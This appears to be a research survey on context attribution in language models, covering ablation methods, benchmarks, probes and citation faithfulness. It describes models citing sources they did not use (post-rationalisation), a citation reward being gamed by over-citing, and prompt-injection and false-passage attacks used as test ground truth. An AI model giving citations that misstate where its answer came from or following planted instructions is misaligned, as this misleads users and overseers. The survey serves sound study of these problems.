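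ContextCite has a similar relationship to the LDS. It fits its weights to random ablations, and the LDS measures whether the summed weights also rank other random ablations correctly. ContextCite would fail this test if the segments interacted strongly or if it had used too few ablations. But there is no particular reason to expect a high LDS from a method that estimates something else. TokenShapley's low LDS mostly confirms that a nearest-neighbour vote is a poor guide to the effect of deletions. Trinh and colleagues conclude that measures based on likelihood tend to favour methods built on the same assumptions.

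A method can also score well by searching directly for explanations that do well on the measure. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, studied models that classify text. One measure was how far a model's confidence falls when the words in an explanation are missing. Their search program tries many sets of words and keeps the one that scores best. With the same amount of computing, its explanations beat those of LIME, the older method that ContextCite resembles, by up to 20.8 percentage points. Another measure was how confident the model stays when it sees only the chosen words. On that measure, trying random sets and keeping the best beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons.

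One answer to the charge of circularity is to define influence as the effect of removal. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) adopt this definition in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Their method, AT2, starts from attention weights, which a model computes in many units called heads. It learns how much each head should count by fitting the effects of random ablations, which they describe as a source of "ground-truth for influence". It can then score new answers without ablations, and on the same two measures it does about as well as methods that ablate every new context. Attention weights therefore contain much information about the effects of deletions, and averaging them over all heads loses much of it.

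Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, also take leave-one-out as the target and prove how much computation it requires. They let each token be partly suppressed, with a weight between 0 (kept) and 1 (removed), and assume that the model is *stable*, which roughly means that complicated interactions between tokens contribute little. Their algorithm then estimates every leave-one-out value to within an error of order $\varepsilon$, with high probability, using a number of model evaluations proportional to

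$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

This number does not grow with the length of the context, and they prove that no algorithm of the kind they consider can do substantially better. ContextCite's weighted sum has no such guarantee.

These methods and measures are well matched if influence means the effect of deleting text. That definition does not help someone who wants to know what the model used when it had the whole context.

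### What a high score establishes

A method with a high LDS accurately predicts how the probability of an answer changes when parts of the context are removed. A method with a high top-k drop finds a small set of segments whose removal makes the answer much less likely. Both results apply to the model tested, on contexts like those in the test.

Removal tests are useful when someone intends to delete text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer HotpotQA questions, used ContextCite to select between 2 and 16 of the sources behind each answer, and had the model answer again from those alone. The second answers were better on average. Their explanation is that the model sometimes finds the right passage but misreads it because of irrelevant text around it, so the sources of a wrong answer can lead to a right one when that text is removed.

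High averages are much weaker evidence about questions that the model can answer from memory. In one TyDi QA example, Llama-3-8B had an article about the Australian politician Robert Askin in its context and correctly named his party, the Liberal Party. ContextCite's highest score was 0.039, which multiplies the odds of the answer by 1.04. When ContextCite attributed one sentence of a news summary, its highest score was 34.3. Llama-3-8B may have been able to name Askin's party from memory, or the article may have mentioned it repeatedly. In either case, the top-k drop would be near zero for both good and bad methods.

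Such examples add almost nothing to any method's average drop, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the questions for which the context matters. Trinh and colleagues point out that a method can therefore rank well even if its scores are distorted whenever the context overlaps with the model's knowledge.

### When deletion changes the meaning

Deleting a sentence removes its information and can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. "He" refers to Charlie, but if the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John. If a user asked who visits San Francisco, this deletion would make the answer "Charlie" less likely, partly because Charlie's name is gone and partly because the context now gives a different answer. The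 score for the deleted sentence combines both effects.

Other ways of removing text may cause less damage. For HotpotQA, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept a document's title for as long as any of its sentences remained, which helps show who or what those sentences are about. Liaw and colleagues leave the text in place and gradually mask the model's attention to it. They note that there is no consensus on how to implement partial removal, and that some implementations would violate their stability assumption. Two researchers could report different leave-one-out scores for the same context because they removed the text differently.

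A further problem arises within the answer. Suppose the context gives a man's year of birth, and the model writes that he was born in 1990 and then that he is 34 years old. To attribute the second statement, ContextCite keeps the first one in place and measures

$$p(\text{``He is 34 years old''} \mid C, Q, \text{``He was born in 1990''})$$

The model can infer the age from its own previous sentence, so deleting the year from the context may have little effect. The statement still depends on the context, but only through that earlier sentence. The top-k drop would not reveal the omission, because it calculates the probability in the same way.

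This could be more common in models that write long intermediate thoughts before they answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry observe that the final response is often a condensed version of the thoughts, and they use AT2 to attribute the response to the thoughts. If a researcher deletes a document but leaves the thoughts in place, the response may hardly change, even if the thoughts came from the document.

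### Inputs unlike the training data

An older objection, from work on images, is that a model may do badly after a deletion because the deleted part was important or just because the altered input is strange. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained a network that recognised objects in photographs with 76.7% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information, and the first network had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

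Hooker and colleagues' solution, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), removes the pixels a method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains new networks on the result, and measures their accuracy. By this test, several popular attribution methods were no better than random rankings. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they test are not the one the method explained, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is gone.

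Retraining also introduces a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution scores across neighbouring pixels. Blurring uses no knowledge of the network, so it cannot make the scores more informative about it, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be the shape of the deleted region. Networks retrained on photographs of birds were 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. Blurred scores tend to mark solid patches for deletion, which lowers accuracy more and so improves the ROAR result.

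Hase and colleagues reject the original objection but still worry about unfamiliar inputs. They argue that, for a single trained model, removing part of the input clearly caused the output to change. Asking what would have happened if the input had been familiar is, in their view, asking about another model with different training. Their own concern is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. They imagine a model that classifies single words and an explanation that replaces the word with a special "mask" token. Because this token was absent from the model's training on the task, the output for it, and hence the explanation, owes little to what the model learned.

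They propose including damaged inputs in training, and for each training text they added a copy with 50% to 95% of the words missing. The resulting models lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average but handled missing words far better. Removing words also affected them less. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the most damaging words that a random search found lowered the confidence of ordinary models by 56 points and of the specially trained models by 32. So a large part of the effect in ordinary models may have come from the input being unlike their training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trains models in a similar way and adds a statistical check that the damaged inputs resemble the training data.

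These studies of text used fairly small classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. For large language models, putting a few damaged examples in the prompt would take less compute than retraining. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested this on OLMo 3, an open language model, by deleting nouns from the text. Five examples with their nouns missing did not consistently help more than five intact ones. The share of its performance that the model kept differed by at most six points, in either direction.

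How much unusual inputs matter for context attribution depends on what is deleted. Removing one document leaves an ordinary prompt, because search systems retrieve varying numbers of documents. Removing a random half of the sentences from a Wikipedia article leaves a stranger one, and ContextCite and the LDS both rely on ablations of this kind. The remaining text is still mostly readable, so the effect is probably much milder than for an image with 90% of its pixels missing, but the experiments on images and small classifiers do not show how much milder. Unusual inputs are also less of a concern for an engineer who plans to shorten the context, because the engineer wants to know how the model will respond to the shorter version, however unusual it looks.

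### Removal as a training signal

Deletion effects have also become a way to train models. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use them to improve the citations that a model writes after each statement. If the model makes statement $r$ and cites the set of sentences $E$, the reward adds the fall in log-probability when $E$ is missing to the change when only $E$ remains:

$$\big[\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)\big] + \big[\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)\big] = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

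The model proposes ten sets of citations for a statement, and SelfCite keeps the set with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues then train the model to prefer such citations to its original ones. Training and selection together raised citation F1, which balances completeness against accuracy, from 73.8 to 79.1 on LongBench-Cite, a test with long documents. ContextCite reached 68.9 with 256 ablations, using a related model. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement, so the test measured corroboration, while the reward measures contribution. The improvement suggests that, in documents like these, sentences that contribute to a statement often support it too.

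During training, the model could also raise its reward by citing more sentences, because removing more text tends to lower the statement's probability further. Chuang and colleagues countered this by adding random nearby citations to the rejected examples, so that length no longer distinguished them from the preferred ones. Without this step, the average citation on HotpotQA grew from 106 to 153 tokens, and citation accuracy fell from 82% to 63%.

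Trinh and colleagues name SelfCite as a case where mistaking such scores for direct evidence could mislead. When the model can state a fact without the context and no deletion changes the probability of its statement, the reward is zero whether the model cites the supporting sentence or a random one.

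## Human and automatic judgements of which passage supports a claim

GPT-4o graded SelfCite's citations by whether the cited sentences supported each statement. People have long made the same kind of judgement. For example, the crowd workers who wrote HotpotQA's questions also marked the sentences that support each answer. Collecting such labels doesn't require deleting text or having access to the model. Researchers can grade an attribution method against them by measuring precision $P$, the share of the method's chosen sentences that the annotators also marked, and recall $R$, the share of the annotators' sentences that the method found. They usually combine the two as $F1 = 2PR/(P + R)$.

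### Tracing finished text to its sources

Finding every supporting sentence in a long document by hand is slow, so *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) divided the work between software and people. It took answers and summaries from three existing collections, covering 11 scenarios in English and Chinese, including news stories, meetings and government reports. For each sentence in these texts, three search methods proposed ten possible sources each, and GPT-4o chose among those that at least two methods had found. Eight graduate students then corrected its choices and read the documents for anything it had missed. For one sentence, which mentioned a new library's 12,000 books and digital reading machines, GPT-4o had missed the two source sentences with these facts. The students spent about 510 hours on 4,388 English and 811 Chinese sentences.

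The labels also record how each sentence relates to its sources. A *quotation* copies all or part of a source, a *compression* condenses one or more sources, and an *inference* states something a source only implies. A fourth category covers everything else, including contradictions. The boundary between quotation and compression is unclear because the paper's definitions count paraphrases as compression, but its labelling scheme counts them as quotation.

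Zhu and colleagues gave a tenth of the examples to different annotators and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.60 and 0.74 for identifying the source sentences, and between 0.49 and 0.62 for labelling the relation. All the annotators started from GPT-4o's suggestions, which may have raised these figures.

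Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the 11 models tested, all from early 2025 or before. Its overall F1 was 51.2 when it chose from search results but only 9.6 when it worked from the full text. The 51.2 averages an F1 of about 64 for finding the sources and 39 for the harder task of also naming the relation.

None of these models wrote the texts, so a high score shows that a model can find support for a sentence someone else wrote. The labels contain no information about what caused any model's answer.

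### Writing questions around chosen sentences

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, start from the sources instead. Their method, SynQA, follows links between Wikipedia articles and takes a sentence from each. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then writes a question and answer based on those sentences, which become the label. To make the task harder, the method puts the sentences back in their articles and, for each of these articles, adds up to three others on similar subjects. (For the part of the data that imitates conversations, the model reads one article and reports which sentences support each answer, so there the label is the model's own judgement.)

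In the paper's example, the chosen sentences state that Michael Jordan won six championships with the Chicago Bulls, that the Bulls play at the United Center, and that the United Center is an arena in Chicago. The question is in which arena Jordan won those championships, and the answer given is the United Center. But the arena opened in 1994, after Jordan's first three titles, so the sentences do not establish the answer. SynQA can produce about a million examples because nobody checks them one by one.

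There were no human annotators, so there is no agreement between annotators to report. The evidence for the labels is that a small model trained on them predicts human labels well in other datasets. The table gives F1 scores. QuAC and CoQA are conversation datasets, with the questions rewritten to make sense on their own.

| Model | Trained on | SQuAD | HotpotQA | QuAC | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
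| Llama 70B | Nothing specific to the task | 95.5 | 52.5 | 88.7 | 79.8 |
| Llama 1B | Existing questions, with support marked by models | 93.0 | 54.3 | 75.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 1B | SynQA | 96.1 | 78.2 | 91.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 1B | Human labels from SQuAD and HotpotQA | 98.3 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 74.8 |

Writing questions around chosen sentences gave much better training data than asking models to mark the support for existing questions. Human labels still gave the best results on the two datasets they came from.

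Radevski and colleagues also tested whether highlighting the supporting sentences helps people check answers. With the SynQA model's highlights, twelve participants took 149 seconds per answer and judged 86% of the answers correctly, compared with 172 seconds and 84% without highlights. With highlights from an untrained 1B model, accuracy fell to 77%. Twelve people are too few to settle the size of these effects, but the study measures whether highlights help people check answers, which is the purpose of support labels. Someone checking a claim needs a passage that confirms or refutes it, and doesn't need to know whether the model used that passage.

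### Entailment models as annotators

An *entailment model* automates the judgement. It takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. To check a citation, a researcher supplies the cited passage and then the statement, and counts the statement as supported if the probability is high enough.

How well this reproduces human judgement varies widely. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight automatic scorers with human support labels. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a scorer ranks a random supported statement above a random unsupported one, so 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for three of the scorers on five datasets:

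| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore, a measure of word similarity | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The general entailment model was the best of all eight on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but close to chance on LFQA, which has long answers and long evidence. It was also the best on HAGRID, which has long answers but much shorter evidence, so long answers alone don't explain the failure on LFQA. Another entailment model, trained on fact-checking data, reached 0.72 on LFQA. A researcher who picks a checker because it did well on one dataset may get nearly random labels on another.

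Ding and colleagues also used large language models as judges, having Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 statements. The two models agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.83, but only moderately with the human labels, at about 0.47. Two models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that their labels are correct.

Even a perfect checker of this kind would measure only whether a passage supports a claim, not whether the model used the passage. *Cited but Unused* found that entailment checkers did no better than chance at distinguishing answers the model remembered from answers it took from the context.

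### Correct citations and faithful ones

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a document supporting a statement and a model using that document to produce it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents that a search system has found. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. It is *faithful* if the document was also among those the model received and had a causal effect on the statement.

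Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the model answered from memory and then looked for a supporting document, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalisation*. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell them apart. Their definition of faithfulness is stricter than contributive attribution, because it excludes a citation to a sentence that the model misread and that caused it to make a false statement.

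They derive a testable condition from the definition. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, a faithful citation should stay the same too.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested this condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase. Then they ran the model again and counted how often it cited the altered passage for the phrase. They assumed that a bare phrase with no facts around it does not justify citing a passage.

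Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run without the planted words. The table shows how often each model cited the altered passage on Natural Questions, with the control rate subtracted for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Where the phrase went | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated passage | 12% | 10.8% |
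| A relevant passage that the answer had not cited | 57% | 14.0% |
| A passage cited for another statement | 55% | 13.0% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise their result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. But all three figures for Command R+, including the 12%, come from contexts that the researchers had altered to elicit unfaithful citations, so none of them is an estimate of how often the model attaches citations after the fact in ordinary use.

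The percentages also leave out about a third of the runs, in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so it may sometimes have kept its original citation and also cited the altered passage.

Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence and counted every run. In one case, their model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. They then copied four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

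Their control matters most for passages that the answer had already cited for something else. The model cited 79–90% of these passages after they were altered, depending on the dataset, if citations anywhere in the new answer are counted. It had cited all of them before any planting, so this high rate does not by itself show post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues counted citations for the planted phrase itself, so their 55% need not have this flaw, though they ran no control to check.

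The rate for relevant, uncited passages also varied by dataset, from 14.8% on HAGRID to 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses web text instead of Wikipedia. Other researchers had trained three search agents from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. These agents did no better, and one was slightly worse on RAGTruth.

The meaning of a moved citation is open to dispute. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and the altered passage does contain the words of its answer, so Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it could count as following the instructions. The test also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. A model could read the answer in the article about Ledger and then choose a citation by matching words. Its citation would move in the same way, even though the original citation had pointed to the right source. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wording influences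 citations, but much weaker evidence about where the answers came from.

### How an 8-billion-parameter model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that states the answer and once with a distractor, a similar sentence about something else. The prompt told the model to add a citation only if the document was relevant.

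They then used *activation patching*, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measures how the behaviour changes. Let $L$ be the model's raw score for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, minus its score for a full stop. The effect of copying a clean state into the distractor run is

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{distractor}}}{L_{\text{relevant}} - L_{\text{distractor}}}$$

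A score of 1 means that the copied part alone fully restores the preference for citing, and 0 means that it has no effect.

The word "Uganda" in the question was one influential position. The question is identical in both runs, but the model's internal state at that word depends on whether the document also mentions Uganda. Swapping this state was enough to restore or break the citation. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most influential. Citing therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the document and the question name the same thing.

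van Dort and Heuss could also change the citations while leaving the answers almost untouched. Strengthening the parts that favour citing by a factor of 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations. Weakening the parts that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones, with a slight loss of accuracy. This fits their suggestion that the model cites by a process running alongside the one that answers.

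The experiment is biased towards this result, though. When the distractor is about a different country, the model can tell the documents apart just by checking for the name "Uganda". A distractor about Uganda that omitted its capital would show whether the model checks anything more. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they cannot say how far the two processes overlap.

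### When support is evidence of use

Support labels are evidence of which passage the model used if it could not have known or guessed the fact without the context. For example, if a user asks for the notice period in a private contract and only one clause states it, a correct answer almost certainly came from that clause. An attribution method that ranks another clause first is then probably wrong about which clause the model used.

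Ordinary test sets rarely guarantee this. Some of TROVE's documents date from after 2022, which once kept them out of training data, but newer models may have trained on them. Because of the copies that Yuan and colleagues found, the marked passage may also not be the only possible source. When a model answers from memory, a faithful method may correctly select no passage, which gives it a recall of zero on that question.

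## Test sets in which only one source could have supplied the answer

The private contract works as evidence because the model could not have seen it in training. Researchers can create the same situation on purpose. A fact in an answer comes from the context or from the model's weights, so if a test rules out one source, a correct answer must have come from the other. This labelling by elimination produces a *provenance label*, a record of an answer's source that follows from the test's design.

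Such a label is independent of any attribution method and of anyone's opinion about which passage supports what. It is reliable only if the model really can't use the closed source and can't easily guess the answer. A model asked to name a country, for example, may be right by luck.

### Sorting names by whether the model knows them

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) applies this idea to three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its test set, AttriWiki, starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. Software finds the names of people, places and other entities in each passage and drops any that closely resemble the page's title. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then picks up to three of the remaining names.

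The next step is to find out whether the model under study can produce each name without seeing it. One passage is about the Battle of Evesham in 1265, and the name is King Henry III. The model gets three prompts:

- a dialogue in which one speaker can't remember who was king of England during the battle, and the other is about to say;
- a plain question asking who the king was;
- the passage itself, cut off just before the name first appears.

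A name counts as known if the model gives it in response to any of the three; otherwise it counts as unknown. Brink and colleagues chose this lenient rule because they most wanted to avoid calling a name unknown when the model knew it, in which case either source could have supplied the answer.

For a known name, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the passage to remove every mention of it, so the model being tested can only get the name from its weights. For an unknown name, GPT-4o-mini keeps the mentions and removes a different name, so that both kinds of passage have been edited. It also ends each passage with an unfinished sentence, "The [description] is called", for the tested model to complete. The number of examples ranged from 24,336 for Qwen to 27,244 for Llama. Brink and colleagues prefer this design to labels from passages that contradict the model's knowledge, because they think those labels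 confuse where an answer came from with how the model settles a conflict.

The label describes only where the name came from. When the model produces "Henry III" from memory, its answer still depends on the description of the battle to indicate which king is meant. Deleting that description would make the answer much less likely, so the description could get a high leave-one-out score even though the label is "memory". To grade ContextCite on AttriWiki, one would first have to separate the text that poses the question from the text that answers it.

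### Predicting the source from hidden states

Brink and colleagues used their labels to train *probes*, small classifiers that predict the source of an answer from the model's hidden states. A language model has a stack of layers, and each layer $\ell$ produces its own hidden state $h_\ell$. The main probe takes a weighted average of these and passes it to a logistic regression:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{h} + b)$$

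Training determines the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, which sum to 1, along with $w$ and $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability $p$ that the answer came from memory. A second probe replaces the logistic regression with a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

The researchers tested the probes on passages from pages not used in training. They report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels so that the more common label doesn't dominate. The linear probe scored between 0.91 and 0.92 using the hidden state at the first token of the answer. The best result was 0.96, from the MLP at the last token of the name.

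The linear probe also worked on two other datasets without further training, with accuracies from 0.92 to over 0.99. One was SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Brink and colleagues kept only the questions that the model could not answer without the paragraph, so the right label was always "context". The other was WebQuestions, which has no passages, so the right label was always "memory".

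### What else the probe could be detecting

These last two results alone don't show that the probe detects where an answer came from, because a probe that only detected whether the prompt contained a passage would score perfectly on both datasets. To rule this out, Brink and colleagues took SQuAD questions that the model could answer from memory and paired them with random paragraphs. The probe still labelled 92% of the answers as coming from memory.

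Another possible shortcut is the subject matter, because the names a model knows tend to be famous. Classifiers trained on the passages alone reached a macro-F1 of 0.65 to 0.67. Passages with unknown names had more phrases like "born in", and the others had more general vocabulary such as "countries". This bias is too weak to explain scores above 0.9.

A more serious possibility is that the probe detects whether the words of the answer appear in the prompt. AttriWiki is built so that the name appears in every "context" example and in no "memory" example, so checking for the name would be enough to label the whole dataset correctly. The classifiers trained on passages could not have revealed this problem, because they didn't see the answers. Brink and colleagues tested for it with decoys, passages that contain the exact words of the answer but are about something else. On Llama-3.1-8B, the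 linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.724 and the MLP's to 0.541, which is close to guessing.

The table compares the linear probe with the two simple rules.

| Test | Right label | Rule: is there a passage? | Rule: are the answer's words in the prompt? | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriWiki | Either | No better than chance | Right | 0.91–0.92 |
| SQuAD, answer unknown | Context | Right | Right | 0.92–0.99 |
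| WebQuestions | Memory | Right | Right | 0.96–0.99 |
| SQuAD, answer known, random passage | Memory | Wrong | Right | 0.92 |
| SQuAD with decoys | Memory | Wrong | Wrong | 0.72 |

Only the decoys distinguish the probe from the second rule. If the linear probe responded only to matching words, it would have failed on almost all of them. It did better than that, but was still wrong in more than a quarter of these cases. The labels are also less certain here than elsewhere, because Brink and colleagues did not verify that the decoy passages were irrelevant, and seeing the words there may have helped the model produce those words.

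The model's error rate was up to about 70% higher when it had to rely on memory but the probe classified the source as context, and about 30% higher in the opposite case. This is some further evidence that the probe had learned something about the source, since otherwise it would be unlikely to predict errors in this way.

### Failing to recall a fact is weak evidence of not knowing it

The "memory" labels are fairly reliable, because the model produced the name without seeing it. The "context" labels depend on the model not knowing the answer, which is much harder to establish.

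Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original text leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking first, they could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them. Testing with questions alone would therefore misclassify many encoded facts as unknown. AttriWiki's third prompt, which gives the passage up to the name, closely resembles this encoding test, so it should catch some of these facts.

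Recall can also fail at the first word. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in each of 16 open models, and 40–50% in all but the three least accurate. The 16 included versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The first token gives away part of the answer, so not every corrected error was a fact the model knew. But Sok and colleagues found that the models could also answer most of these questions correctly by reasoning first.

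An AttriWiki passage with an "unknown" name contains the whole name, including its first token. The model could copy the start of the name from the passage and complete it from memory, in which case neither label would be quite right.

Asking the model each question more times would not solve the problem either. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. For 9% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer, yet a classifier trained on its hidden states ranked the right answer above every wrong answer the model gave.

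### Invented facts

If the strongest models have encoded nearly everything on Wikipedia, test builders will run out of real facts that they can safely assume a model doesn't know. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) uses invented claims instead. Jiao, Liao and Sun note that frontier models often know the claims in existing attribution datasets, so a tester can't tell whether a model read the sources or already knew the answer.

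LaunderBench has 100 scenarios about fictional entities. In one, several web pages state that a place called Veramoor was founded in 1204, but they all trace back to an anonymous forum post whose author was guessing. Claude Opus writes the scenarios, and a program sets which page cites which. GPT-5.5 must then report that it has no prior knowledge of the entity or the claim. This step and checks on the pages themselves rejected about 40% of first drafts. Ninety-six of the scenarios also have a control version, in which at least two independent records support the claim.

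The benchmark tests whether models mistake repetition for independent evidence. It doesn't grade attribution methods, but it does show what researchers can learn when models can't answer from memory. In one experiment, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of page sets that were identical except for two citations. The pages all traced back to one origin in one version and to two in the other. GPT-5.5 presented the claim as established in 4 of the 100 cases with one origin and 93 of the 100 with two, while GPT-4o did so in every case. No model could have known the claims beforehand and nothing else in the pages had changed, so the citations must have made the difference for GPT-5.5.

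Because the date is invented, an answer of "1204" must have come from the pages, but it could have come from any of them, since they all give that date. A test of a context attribution method would need the invented fact to appear in only one passage.

Inventing facts is also a better guarantee than GPT-5.5's report, which is itself a kind of recall test. However, Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that fictional pages lack the ambiguity and the reputations of real sources, and models can notice that something is artificial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to treat 13 of the 96 well-supported claims as established, citing the placeholder web addresses ending in ".example". Once researchers publish invented facts, later models may also learn them in training.

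### Planted text that dictates the output

A third approach is to choose an output that the model would not normally produce, then plant text in the context to cause that output. The planted text may be an instruction that the model follows or a false statement that it bases its answer on. Wang and colleagues chose attacks of this kind to evaluate TracLLM, partly because the tester knows which text caused the output.

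Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranks the planted text first more than 95% of the time. The cases came from three setups of very different sizes:

| Model and type of planted text | Successful attacks | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, found by automated search | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, found by automated search | 91 | 98.8% | 100% |

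Most of the cases are from Llama-3-8B, so the overall figure mainly reflects that model. In one of the misses, ContextCite was probably right and the label wrong. The planted text was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, but ContextCite gave its highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, apparently because of that sentence.

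One safeguard is to measure how often the target output appears when nobody has planted anything. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the target output for planted instructions never appeared without them. The target answer for false passages appeared without them on 5% of questions in Natural Questions, 9% in MS MARCO and 17% in HotpotQA. Planting three false passages raised the HotpotQA rate to 68%, so up to a quarter of those successes might have happened anyway.

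Wang and colleagues compared several methods by having each return five passages and measuring precision, the share that contained planted text. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with five planted instructions or five false passages:

| Method | Instructions, MuSiQue | False passages, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Shapley value, estimated | 0.68 | 0.82 |
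| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Standalone score | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Any one of the planted texts is usually enough on its own, so the standalone score does well and leave-one-out does badly, as it does with other duplicates. Wang and colleagues also built attacks that need two planted texts together, and ran them on GPT-4o-mini. When the planted texts were instructions, the standalone score found only 14% of them, while TracLLM found 95%. The tester knew the source in both experiments, but how well the standalone score did depended on whether one planted text was enough or two were needed.

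Planted text is also easy to find by matching words, because it often contains the output it is meant to produce. Wang and colleagues also tried embedding similarity, which doesn't use the model that produced the output. On MuSiQue it had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61, while ContextCite had 0.72 and 0.60. A method therefore has to do considerably better than embedding similarity before its score is evidence that it has found what the model used. TracLLM did, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.77.

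These tests are a good guide for someone investigating an attack but a weaker one for ordinary answers, because a planted text that overrides everything else has an unusually large effect. In one of the handwritten cases, the planted instruction changed only a detail of the answer, and ContextCite did not rank it first.

### When both sources are open

Unlike these testers, most users ask about things the model partly knows, and give it documents that partly repeat what it knows. Trinh and colleagues find that existing attribution methods fail in this situation. Wang and colleagues leave it to future work, but suggest measuring the probability of the output with no context and inferring that memory contributed if that probability is high. A high probability only shows that memory could have supplied the answer. AttriWiki decides that a name is known in the same way.

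Brink and colleagues ran their probe on SQuAD questions that the model could answer either from memory or from the passage. The probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context. They conclude that models overwhelmingly use the context when both sources are available, and that the probe is not just detecting whether the model has stored the fact. The second conclusion is sound, since the model had stored all these facts and the probe still labelled most of the answers "context".

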